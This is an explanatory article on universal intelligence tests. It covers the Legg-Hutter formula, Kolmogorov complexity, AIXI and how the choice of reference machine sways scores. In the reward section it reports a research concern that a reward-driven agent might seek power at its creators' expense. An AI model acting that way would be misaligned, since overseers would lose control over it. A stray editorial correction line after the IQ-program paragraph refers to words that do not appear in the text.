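# Universal intelligence tests as a measure of progress toward artificial general intelligence

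## What a universal intelligence test is

A universal intelligence test is a procedure for scoring any agent, whether a person, an animal or a computer program, on a single scale of ability. Its designers calculate the difficulty of each problem from a mathematical definition instead of judging it by eye. The idea grew out of work in theoretical computer science in the late 1990s and took its present shape in 2010, when *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) listed the requirements for such a test and proposed one. "Universal" here has its everyday sense of applying to all, but it has technical meanings in the computer science terms "universal machine" and "universal distribution", which both appear below.

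A common scale would be one way to track progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. Definitions differ. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) sets the threshold at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", while *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) treats human-level AGI as a region on a continuum with no sharp threshold.

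### Why existing scores do not compare

Suppose a chess program has a rating of 2,800, a child has an IQ of 110, and a chatbot has passed a Turing test. There is no formula for converting any of these results into another.

A chess rating measures chess ability well by summarising wins and losses against other players. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) groups chess with Jeopardy! and the multiplication of large numbers as tasks that people once thought took intelligence and that engineers then built separate machines to do. An obvious fix is to add more games. One proposal, the Turing Ratio, would rate systems by pairwise comparison over a broad range of tasks, much as chess federations rate players. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) object that it leaves open which tasks to include and how much each should count, which is most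 of the problem in designing such a test.

IQ tests cover a broader range of abilities than chess does, but an IQ score places a person relative to a population whose average is set at 100. Machines have no such population. A programmer can make a machine behave in any computable way, including failing every easy item and solving the hard ones, so the "average machine" has no meaning.

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) illustrates the problem with a program of about 960 lines of Perl code, written as a third-year undergraduate project. The program searched each question for keywords to identify its type, then applied a fixed rule. For number series, it checked for arithmetic progressions, geometric progressions, Fibonacci series and similar patterns. For word-fragment puzzles, it searched a list of 25,143 words. It averaged 96.27 over 12 IQ tests,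 with scores from 59 to 112.5. It did best on tests heavy in mathematics and pattern-finding, and badly on those that relied on language and general knowledge.

The program's IQ score of 96 overstates its ability. Sanghi and Dowe reformatted most of the questions by hand before entering them, and where the program could not take a question at all (pictures, for instance), they credited it with the average result of guessing, 1/n of a mark for n options. Even so, the program shows that a machine can do well on these puzzles without being generally intelligent. It could do nothing else, whereas a person who scores 96 can hold down a job and find the way home. Skill at completing series goes along with many other abilities in people, but it need not in a program.

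[Correction: delete the stray words "I-beam and all" from the paragraph above; they are a slip of mine.]

In 2011 Douglas Detterman, then editor of the journal *Intelligence*, proposed getting around this by having experts assemble a new battery of IQ tests for the computer to take. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied that such a battery would work like a CAPTCHA, the distorted-letter puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. Its makers would have to replace it whenever programs improved, and it would measure the current gap between people and machines. Their reply is stronger against a battery chosen to defeat today's machines than against a broad one chosen without that aim, though the missing population is a problem for both.

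In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. The test gives a pass or fail rather than a degree of intelligence, and the result depends on the judge. Legg and Hutter recount that one judge took a person for a machine because the judge thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a newer experiment with nearly 500 people, in which interrogators chatted with a person and a language model at once. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its instructions gave it a persona to play, and the same model 36% of the time without one. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, got 23% and GPT-4o got 21%, although any sensible scale of intelligence would place GPT-4o far higher. Ben Bergen, a co-author of the study, concludes that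 the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

### The requirements

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe started from the properties a scientific measurement of intelligence ought to have:

- It applies to any kind of agent, biological or computational, and favours none.
- It rests on precise computational definitions of environment, action, goal, score and time.
- It measures intelligence in the most general sense of the word.
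- It can score systems that exist now and systems that people build later, up to and beyond human intelligence.
- It works at any level of ability and at any speed, from inept to brilliant and from very slow to very fast.
- Its precision grows with testing time, and an examiner who stops early still gets an estimate.

They conceded that a measurement meeting all of this might be impossible, and that no earlier test had managed it.

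*On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) describes a test in which the task is the same for every examinee but the interface, such as a screen and keyboard, changes to suit each one. A fair interface neither adds nor hides information about the task. A universal test is meant for examinees about whom nothing is known, so it need not replace specialised tests. For people, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo still recommend IQ tests, which are more efficient because their makers know so much about the test-takers.

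### Agents, environments and rewards

An examiner cannot explain the rules to a chimpanzee, so psychologists who test animals use rewards instead. Researchers also use rewards in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from them. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe use rewards for every examinee. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment is a task or world that responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number that measures how well the agent is doing.

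In their example, a chimpanzee faces three buttons and three cells, one of which holds a ball. Pressing a button is the action, the position of the ball is the observation, and the reward is 1 (a banana) or 0 (no banana). The session opens with a free banana. After that, the chimpanzee earns a banana whenever it presses the button that matches the ball's cell. The ball then appears in a random cell for the next round. A chimpanzee that has worked out the rule earns a banana every round, so it collects 30 over 30 rounds. One that always presses the left button earns a banana in one round out of three, so it collects about 10.

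The session can be written as a string of symbols: reward, observation, action, reward, observation, action, and so on. The agent is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after the string so far. The environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next reward and observation. Neither rule depends on the reward being fruit, so a program can take the same test with the digits 1 to 3 in place of the cells and a number in place of the banana.

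### Calculating difficulty

One such game tells an examiner little. A test needs many problems of graded difficulty, and test-makers usually find the grades by watching people attempt the items. Their standard tool is item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers together, from a population's answers. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, use a version in which the probability of a right answer is

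P = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.702 × a × (θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong from weak. When ability equals difficulty the chance is 50%. One unit above, it is 85% if a is 1 and only 70% if a is 0.5.

These estimates depend on who took the test. Takayama and Shimizu point out that asking one model the same question many times adds no new test-takers, and warn against reading "ability" here as general intelligence. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, notes that the method cannot rate an item that nobody has yet solved, which looks like the more serious problem for testing advanced machines.

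Universal tests derive a problem's difficulty from the problem itself. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The string 1010101010101010 can be produced by a short program, "print 10 eight times", while a string of coin tosses usually has no program much shorter than itself. The saving for the repeating string is trivial at sixteen characters but enormous at sixteen million.

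Program length depends on the programming language. The computer or language in which the count takes place is the reference machine, and it must be universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation. Two reference machines U and V can disagree about an object x, but only up to a limit that does not depend on x:

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c(U, V)

A translator lets one machine run the other's programs, so switching machines increases an object's Kolmogorov complexity, K, by at most the length of the translator. For short objects, that length can still be greater than K itself.

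The universal distribution gives an object of complexity K the weight 2^(−K). An object with a complexity of 10 bits gets 1/1,024, one of 11 bits gets half as much, and one of 20 bits gets about a millionth. This is a numerical form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. A test-maker can use the same weights to decide how much each environment counts.

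K has a serious practical defect, which is that no program can compute it in general. To confirm that a program is the shortest, one would have to rule out all the shorter ones, and some of those run on and on with no sign of whether they will ever stop. Leonid Levin's variant, Kt, avoids this by charging for time:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of (program length in bits + log₂ of running time in steps)

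Suppose two programs print the same string. Levin's measure adds a program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes. A 10-bit program that takes 1,024 (2^10) steps has a total of 10 + 10 = 20 bits. An 18-bit program that takes 4 steps has the same total, 18 + 2 = 20 bits, even though it is 8 bits longer.

The sum reflects how long a blind search for the program would take. A solver who knows nothing about the string can try out programs systematically, giving each a growing allowance of steps. Hernández-Orallo explains that this search reaches a given program in a time of at most 2^length × steps. That is 2^10 × 1,024 for the slow program and 2^18 × 4 for the fast one. Both come to 1,048,576, whose base-2 logarithm is 20. Each extra bit of Kt doubles the search time. People and language models bring knowledge to the problem, so Kt is better read as an upper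 bound on difficulty.

Kt is computable because any program that prints the string, even one that just lists it, gives an upper bound on Kt. Only finitely many programs are short enough to fall below that bound, and each can run for only a limited number of steps before exceeding it, so a computer can try them all, though this may take a very long time.

### Passive and interactive tests

In a passive test, the agent's actions can change its rewards but not what it observes next. Such a test usually asks the agent to continue a sequence, such as 3, 6, 12, 24. The C-test, which grades the difficulty of its sequences by Kt, is a passive test. The chimpanzee's game is also strictly passive, since the ball moves at random whatever the animal presses.

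The game would become interactive if each press also decided where the ball went next. If one cell also gave double the reward, the chimpanzee would have to plan, because giving up a banana now could lead to better rounds later. Legg and Hutter favour tests of this kind because success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". Hernández-Orallo and Dowe agree that acting draws on planning, attention and memory as well as on finding patterns. Their 2010 table of the field lists the C-test under passive environments. Under interactive environments, it lists a definition, Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure, but has a question mark in place of a test.

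## The formula for universal intelligence

The universal intelligence measure began with a survey of definitions of intelligence. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 70-odd definitions, 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. A few would not help anyone build a test, such as the psychologist E. G. Boring's, which equates intelligence with whatever intelligence tests measure. Many of the others describe intelligence as something an individual shows in dealing with its surroundings, link it to success at some goal, and stress adapting to new goals and situations. Legg and Hutter put these shared features into one sentence, which defines intelligence as how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

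In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) invite readers to compare this definition with ten existing ones, such as W. F. Dearborn's "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience". The comparison gives the definition less support than it seems to, because they chose those ten for taking a similar view.

Legg and Hutter also discuss definitions that differ from theirs. Lewis Terman defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly, which they say only moves the problem to defining abstract thinking. V. A. C. Henmon included the possession of knowledge, and they ask whether a library would then be intelligent. A statement signed by 52 experts lists abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of such abilities, whatever they are, because an agent might succeed by means that people lack. Their definition therefore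 concerns what an agent achieves and leaves its inner workings open, a choice that much of the later criticism is about.

### From the sentence to the formula

The sentence mentions an agent, environments and goals, of which goals are the hardest to formalise. Legg and Hutter use rewards, as in the chimpanzee's game, and take the agent's goal to be collecting as much reward as it can. If a designer built a goal into the agent instead, each agent could pursue only one.

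They illustrate this with a two-coin game. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up (0, 1 or 2) and wins a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess 1, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes its guess.

The formula adds up how well the agent does in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

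- Υ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the agent π (pi).
- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and μ (mu) is one of them.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, so 2^(−K(μ)) is its weight under the universal distribution.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment, between 0 and 1.

The set E is the formal version of "a wide range of environments" and contains only computable ones. Legg and Hutter decided against allowing every possible environment because some have no finite description, so no computer could run them, and most would have little structure for an agent to learn. Computable environments can still involve chance, because the definition only requires that a program can give the probabilities. A short program can do this for an endless run of coin tosses, even though no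 program can reproduce a typical run. Legg and Hutter also point out that no law in standard physics would put the real world outside the set.

Since there are infinitely many environments, they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give the simple ones the most weight, in line with Occam's razor, and argue that IQ tests already depend on the same principle. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The expression 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. A test-maker who marks 10 as correct rewards the simpler explanation.

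The weights depend on each environment's complexity, which is different from its difficulty. A complex environment could still be very easy, for example if it had elaborate rules but gave the full reward whatever the agent did.

Which agent earns the most total reward can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round, while another explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 a round and then earns 1.0 a round. After 100 rounds, the quick agent leads by 90 to 36. The explorer catches up after 640 rounds and leads from then on.

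Researchers in reinforcement learning usually settle such cases with a discount rate. At a rate of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 if it is ten rounds away and about 0.004 if it is a hundred rounds away. An agent judged this way has little reason to plan much more than 20 rounds ahead. For any discount rate, some tasks require planning further ahead than the rate encourages. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition with no setting to adjust, so they instead require each environment's rewards to add up to no more than 1 over all time.

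If the chimpanzee's button game went on forever, it would break this rule, because one banana per round adds up without limit. Giving half a banana in round one, a quarter in round two and so on would satisfy it. The choice between early and late rewards remains, but each environment now has its own balance between them.

### A specialist and a generalist

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 6 bits. A specialist earns the full reward in the simplest one and nothing in the other two, while a generalist earns 0.6 in all three.

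| | 2 bits | 4 bits | 6 bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 | |
| Specialist's reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Generalist's reward | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | about 0.197 |

The three weights add up to about 0.328, so the generalist scores 0.6 times that, or about 0.197. The specialist scores higher even though it fails completely in two of the three environments. To match it, the generalist would have to earn about 0.76 in every environment. But if the specialist had mastered the 6-bit environment instead of the 2-bit one, it would have scored 1/64, or about 0.016.

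So the formula doesn't reward breadth in itself. Breadth raises an agent's score only by letting it collect reward in more environments, and one very simple environment can outweigh several others. The real sum includes infinitely many environments, which helps the generalist, but simple ones still get more weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticizes this weighting because performance on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determines the score, even though almost all environments are more complex.

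### Ranking some example agents

Legg and Hutter rank a series of imaginary and real agents to see whether the formula gives sensible results. An agent that acts at random comes last, and only an agent that was trying to do badly would score lower. The random agent receives some reward because some environments give reward whatever the agent does, but it exploits no patterns.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low. It can only play chess, and although it would earn a high reward in that environment, chess is complex enough to carry little weight, unlike the environment that suits the specialist in the table.

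A very basic learning program ranks above it. The program keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It would play chess very badly, but it can learn simple patterns in a great many environments.

Legg and Hutter then improve the program in two steps, each with an environment to show the benefit:

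- **More memory.** One environment pays only when the agent's action differs from its previous one, so the best policy is to alternate. The basic program cannot discover this because its table does not record what it did last. A version that remembers the last two rounds can.
- **Looking ahead.** In another environment the agent is at the bottom of a playground slide. Resting there in round k pays 2^(−k−4). Climbing pays nothing, but sliding down in the next round pays 2^(−k), where k is now the number of that next round. Over rounds 1 and 2, resting earns 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.047, while climbing and sliding earns 0.25. Over a whole lifetime the totals are 1/16 and 1/3. A program that looks only at the next reward will mostly rest, and one that adds up the next two will climb.

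These rankings rest on arguments about which environments each agent would do better in, and nobody has calculated the scores. Most of the arguments are convincing. The argument that more memory raises the score is weaker than the others, because a bigger table can hold every pattern that a smaller one can but takes longer to fill, and early rewards count most where rewards shrink from round to round. Legg and Hutter say only that the better-equipped program scores higher "in general", and they concede that it is usually hard to prove which of two more complex agents scores higher.

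Legg and Hutter do not know how highly people would score. A person should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for signals from the human senses. They wonder whether some machine learning algorithms might score about as well as people or better.

### AIXI

The top score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter first described in 2000. AIXI starts out without knowing which environment it is in. In every round it does the following:

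1. It considers every program that could be the environment and discards those that conflict with what it has seen so far.
2. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−length), so that short programs count most.
3. It works out how much reward each possible course of action would bring under each program, up to the end of its life, and averages the results using the weights.
4. It takes the action with the highest average.

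Suppose that only two programs are left, a 5-bit program in which the left button gives a reward and an 8-bit program in which the right button does. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/256, a ratio of 8 to 1. If only the next reward matters, AIXI presses left. If no reward comes, it discards the 5-bit program and presses right.

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the whole procedure into one equation:

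a_k = arg max Σ … max Σ [r_k + … + r_m] × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here a_k is the action in round k, m is the last round, r stands for the rewards, and ℓ(q) is the length of a program q. The last sum runs over the programs that would produce the given history. The alternating "max" and Σ represent planning, in which the agent picks the best action, averages over what the environment might return, picks the best action after that, and so on to the last round.

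AIXI gets the highest score by construction. Legg and Hutter (2006) show in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that the sum over environments equals the agent's expected reward in a single environment, a mixture of all the others. Acting in this mixture is equivalent to acting in an environment drawn at random from the universal distribution. AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises expected reward in the mixture, and Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an earlier ordering of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations. AIXI's first place is therefore not evidence that the measure is good.

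As Genewein and colleagues explain, AIXI is guaranteed that no other agent has a higher weighted average across environments. Other agents can still do better in particular environments. For example, a program written for chess would beat an inexperienced AIXI at chess.

Independent support would have to come from theorems about AIXI's behavior, and these have turned out weaker than they first seemed. In 2007 Legg and Hutter cited a proof that AIXI eventually performs optimally wherever a general agent can, but in 2012 Hutter credited this property to a variant of AIXI. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) then showed that AIXI does not explore enough, so it learns what its own actions are worth but generally not what it would have earned from actions it never tries. Its top score also holds only for the reference machine used to define it.

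AIXI cannot be built, because no computer could finish the calculation for even one move. Hutter calls it more a theory or definition than an algorithm. MC-AIXI-CTW, one of the programs that approximate it, learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. AIXI is no longer the only kind of universal agent. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) presents AIQI, which predicts its future rewards directly instead of modelling the environment. The paper proves that AIQI gets close to optimal in the long run.

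### Learning algorithms and trained models

The formula counts rewards from the first round, before the agent has learned anything about its environment. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI, a learning algorithm, is therefore scored on its whole lifetime, including its early mistakes, whereas a finished language model has already trained on an enormous amount of text before anyone tests it. Comparing the two would be like comparing a newborn with a graduate. Hutter similarly notes that a robot controlled by AIXI would run out of battery without a teacher to guide it at first.

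Genewein and colleagues describe two fairer comparisons. An examiner could compare AIXI with the model's architecture and training procedure, starting both from scratch and counting the rewards over their whole lifetimes. Or the examiner could compare the trained model with an AIXI that had received the same training data. Even then, the model might win on a particular benchmark, because a more specialised algorithm can beat AIXI on a narrow set of tasks. AIXI is certain to outperform the model only as the set of tasks broadens toward all computable tasks.

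An examiner can use the formula to score a trained model as it stands, because the agent π can be anything, even a person pressing keys. But the score would combine what the model had already learned with its ability to learn something new. The same is true of an adult human, who has had decades of training.

Legg and Hutter asked whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. They answered that intelligence is the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows, while solving a hard problem immediately depends on experience. By that standard, a trained model's high benchmark score is weak evidence of universal intelligence, because it may mainly reflect how much the model had already learned.

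### Is there more to intelligence than earning reward?

Legg and Hutter accept that an agent without a goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe its intelligence. They count consciousness, emotion and creativity to the extent that each affects how well the agent does. They also insist that reward is less restrictive than it sounds, because an environment can reward anything from winning a game to solving a puzzle.

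The last point is close to what researchers call the reward hypothesis, the claim that every goal amounts to maximising the running total of a single number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, 2022) sets out the exact conditions that goals must meet for the claim to hold, and some goals do not meet them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a reward cannot express a goal whose outcomes cannot be compared or put on a common scale. A person choosing between a friend and a principle may have such a goal if they find neither option better and do not find the two equally good. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) also disputes the idea that a single number covers the general case and that methods for several objectives are needed only in special cases.

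In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) observe that AIXI represents only agents that maximise an external reward, and they extend it to agents that value whole histories of interaction in other ways. They do this partly for safety, because an agent driven by reward might seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards those creators chose to give it.

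These criticisms are stronger against reward as a theory of goals than against reward as a way to score a test. A test only needs tasks on which success can be scored, and the person torn between a friend and a principle can still play the coin game. However, the formula does not measure the ability to handle goals that conflict in this way.

A more practical problem is that the agent has to pursue the reward. A chimpanzee that has just eaten, or a program built for another goal, may score badly whatever its ability. For the same reason, the random agent in the ranking of example agents comes last only among those that are not trying to fail.

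### Speed and computing cost

In the formula, the environment waits for the agent to act, so an agent that takes a century over each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves in a second. The two would differ in intelligence under several of the definitions that Legg and Hutter collected. Ray Kurzweil's refers to the best use of limited resources, including time, and Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum's refers to finding an adequate solution rapidly.

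Legg and Hutter reply that such limits are superfluous in the definition if every real agent faces them anyway. The limits would be wrong if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computing, since it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human-level abilities would not count as more intelligent than a person merely because its brain was smaller. They value efficiency as an engineering goal, and their measure does reflect how quickly an agent learns from data.

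The rat example is a good reason not to give an agent extra credit for a small brain, but it does little to justify ignoring how long the agent takes to think. Legg and Hutter write that solving a hard problem in the very long run might take little intelligence, since an agent could try a vast number of solutions. Under their formula, trying solutions in the environment can lower the agent's reward, but trying them in its own calculations does not. AIXI does this without limit. That may be acceptable in a theoretical ideal, but an examiner cannot wait indefinitely for a move, which is why Hernández-Orallo and Dowe included time among the things a test must define.

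### Behaviour without understanding

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up its replies in a gigantic table. John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding the language. Both concluded that the right behaviour does not prove intelligence.

Legg and Hutter say they "simply do not care" how an agent gets its results. Understanding has practical importance only if it makes a measurable difference to performance, and the score already includes any such difference.

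This definition leads to the strange conclusion that a finite table of moves, though impossibly large, could be about as intelligent as anything could be. Because an environment's total reward cannot exceed 1, the reward AIXI can expect from very late rounds shrinks toward zero. A table that copied AIXI's moves up to a late enough round could therefore score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Someone who mainly wants to know what a machine can do may accept this conclusion.

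The reply works less well for an actual test. The formula covers every computable environment, so any gap in an agent's abilities lowers its score. A test covers only a sample of environments, so a program with stored answers to the sampled tasks can score as well as a program that learns, then fail on all other tasks. Sanghi and Dowe's program, similarly, could answer IQ questions and do nothing else. An examiner who wants to predict how a machine will do on new tasks therefore has a reason to care how it works inside.

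### A sum that nobody can compute

An exact score would require the Kolmogorov complexity of infinitely many environments, which no program can compute. Legg and Hutter reply that their formula is a definition of intelligence and does not also have to work as a test.

Legg and Hutter compare their definition of intelligence with the mathematical definition of randomness. An infinite sequence is random if it has no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check for every regularity, so in practice people run a large set of statistical tests. If passing those tests were the definition, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all, and it would count as random. Legg and Hutter prefer to keep the strong definition and improve the tests.

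This is a good reason not to define intelligence by a fixed set of tasks, since a programmer could write a program for exactly those tasks. But it does not ensure that a particular test comes close to the true score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg, 2011) describes the measure as only "asymptotically computable", which means a calculation can approach the value without ever reaching it.

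Legg and Hutter suggest a practical version of the test that generates programs at random, uses them as environments and combines the agent's results. They would replace K with a computable measure such as Levin's Kt, which they think is also closer to the ordinary idea of simplicity. They also consider using the programs in order of length, starting with the shortest, but the examiner would then have to reset the agent between environments so that it couldn't learn the order and cheat.

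## How environments are weighted, and why the reference machine matters

In Legg and Hutter's formula, each environment's weight, 2^(−K), depends on the reference machine, but the formula doesn't specify which machine to use. Legg and Hutter relied on the invariance theorem, under which changing the machine changes K by at most the length of a translator program.

### The invariance theorem

Suppose the shortest program for an object is 500 bits long on one machine, and a 100-bit translator lets a second machine run that program. The shortest program for the object on the second machine is then at most 600 bits long.

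If changing the reference machine shifts the complexity of a million-bit object by 100 bits, the difference hardly matters. Changing the machine also has little effect on prediction in the long run, as Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. A program that predicts a computable sequence with the universal distribution makes at most some multiple of the sequence's complexity in mistakes. A new machine raises or lowers that limit by a constant, which matters less as the sequence goes on.

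An intelligence score is more sensitive to the choice of reference machine than K is, because K is in the exponent of each environment's weight. Ten extra bits divide the weight by 1,024, and 100 extra bits divide it by about 10^30. The environments with the shortest programs contribute most of the score, and for them the translator between machines can easily be longer than the program.

The earlier example of the specialist and the generalist shows the effect. The specialist earns the full reward in environment A and nothing in B or C, while the generalist earns 0.6 in all three. The table gives their scores on the original machine and on two others that assign different lengths to the environments.

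| | A | B | C | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original machine | 2 bits | 4 bits | 6 bits | 0.25 | about 0.197 |
| A and C swapped | 6 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits | about 0.016 | about 0.197 |
| A and C one bit different | 3 bits | 4 bits | 5 bits | 0.125 | about 0.131 |

Swapping the lengths of A and C reverses the ranking, although neither agent has changed its behaviour. Even making A one bit longer and C one bit shorter puts the generalist narrowly ahead. The invariance theorem allows far larger differences in length between reference machines.

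### Machines that distort the score

Hibbard (2008) proved in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that a badly chosen reference machine can make nearly the whole score depend on one environment. If that environment is chess, Hibbard's construction gives chess the one-bit program "1". Programs that begin with one to ten 0s followed by a 1 do nothing, and every other environment needs eleven 0s in front of its usual program.

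Chess now has a weight of 1/2, and all other environments combined have less than 1/1,000. Deep Blue, which came near the bottom of Legg and Hutter's ranking, would score about 0.5 if it earned the full reward. An agent that earned 0.6 at chess and 0.9 everywhere else would score just over 0.3. The machine is still universal, and it needs only eleven extra bits to run any program written for the original one. *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* describes an even more extreme machine, on which the contributions of all environments but one cancel out for certain agents, so the remaining environment determines their entire score.

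AIXI uses the same weights to form its expectations, so a poorly chosen reference machine can make the agent act badly as well as distort the score. Leike and Hutter construct two machines that do this.

One reference machine makes AIXI indifferent between its actions when AIXI counts rewards over only a fixed number of rounds, say 100. The machine treats the first 100 bits of every program as instructions for swapping the agent's two buttons, one bit per round. For every program in which the left button gives reward, there is an equally short one in which the right button does. Nothing AIXI does in those 100 rounds affects its expected reward, so every agent gets the same score. The machine has no programs of 100 bits or fewer, and the proof fails if the number of rounds grows while the machine stays the same.

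The other machine makes AIXI dogmatic and does not require a fixed lifetime. Leike and Hutter start with any computable policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions that a program can follow. They then add an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture of environments as long as the agent follows the policy. After the first action that departs from it, the environment gives no further reward.

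Suppose this environment has 100 times the weight of the usual mixture. AIXI then expects a reward of at most about 0.0099 from breaking the rule, so it obeys whenever it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. It never discovers that the threat is empty, because obeying produces the same observations whether or not the threat is real.

The rule can be poor. In a game that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a rule that gets every third bit right gets an average reward of 1/3. A dogmatic AIXI would keep following it and do worse than random guessing. An AIXI that maximized only its next reward would not be held to the rule, because the threat of later punishment could not affect it.

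Leike and Hutter draw three conclusions about the intelligence score:

- An AIXI built on a dogmatic machine can score as close as one likes to the minimum on an ordinary machine.
- An AIXI built on an ordinary machine can score almost nothing on another. It is enough to give a weight of 0.999 to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while the best agents score at least 0.999.
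- Any computable policy, including doing nothing, can come as close as one likes to the top score on some machine.

These theorems assume rewards between 0 and 1, finitely many possible actions and observations, and a discount that makes later rewards count less. They also cover a slightly wider class of environments than Legg and Hutter's formula. Each one shows that a bad reference machine exists, but not that an examiner is likely to pick it.

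*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning (2016)* adds a third bad choice, which stops a computable version of AIXI from taking any action. Extra exploration can help the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence (2025)* mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one possible environment at random, according to its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were the real one. But exploration can be dangerous, since one exploring agent that Leike and Hutter discuss must try actions that it expects to greatly reduce its reward. Exploration also doesn't solve the measurement problem, because an exploring agent's score still depends on the examiner's machine.

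### How much would ordinary machines differ?

Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could alter agents' relative scores. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if both machines were simple, and they thought that natural choices of machine would not particularly affect their ranking of example agents.

Leike and Hutter do not refute Legg and Hutter's expectation, since they call their own bad machines unnatural. But nobody has proved it either, and there is no agreed definition of a natural machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find one by ranking machines on how easily other machines can simulate them, but the calculation had no stable solution.

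Another idea is to accept only reference machines with short translators to and from a standard one. Requiring a short translator in only one direction offers little protection. A dogmatic machine that makes AIXI follow a set rule whenever it expects more than 0.001 reward from doing so needs only 10 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The translator in the opposite direction has to include the rule, so requiring it to be short would exclude complicated rules but not simple ones such as "do nothing". Someone would also still have to choose the standard machine.

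Legg and Hutter are probably right that the choice of reference machine matters little when agents differ greatly in ability. An agent that learns in thousands of environments should beat one that acts at random whether the examiner writes the environments in Python or in Lisp. Close results can depend on the machine, as the one-bit change in the table shows. Anyone who reports a score should therefore name the machine, and a narrow lead means little unless the agent keeps it on several other machines.

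Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, place Universal AI at the far end of a continuum of machine intelligence. But each reference machine has its own AIXI, so which agent sits at that end depends on the choice of machine.

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, suggest that sensitivity to the choice of reference machine could be an advantage, because there are many kinds of intelligence. An examiner could measure chess intelligence by choosing a machine on which chess-like environments have short programs. This is a sensible way to build a family of tests, but it gives up the single scale that a universal test is supposed to provide.

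### The weight on trivial environments

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, much of the score could come from environments too simple to be interesting. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that the environments of at most 4 bits, roughly 16 of them, carry about 95% of the weight. In slides on the same work, they estimate that the 256 environments of at most 8 bits carry 99.6%.

Both figures fit the rule 1 − 2^(−k), which gives 0.938 for 4 bits and 0.996 for 8. The rule assumes that an environment with a one-bit program gets half the weight, two-bit environments get a quarter, and so on. Read strictly, this allows only one environment of each length, so four environments, not 16, would have the 94%. On a reference machine whose shortest environment took 30 bits, environments of at most 4 bits would have no weight.

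The 95% figure is therefore an illustration and does not hold for every reference machine. Hibbard points out that on any machine, a finite number of environments determines all but a tiny part of the score, though that number could be large.

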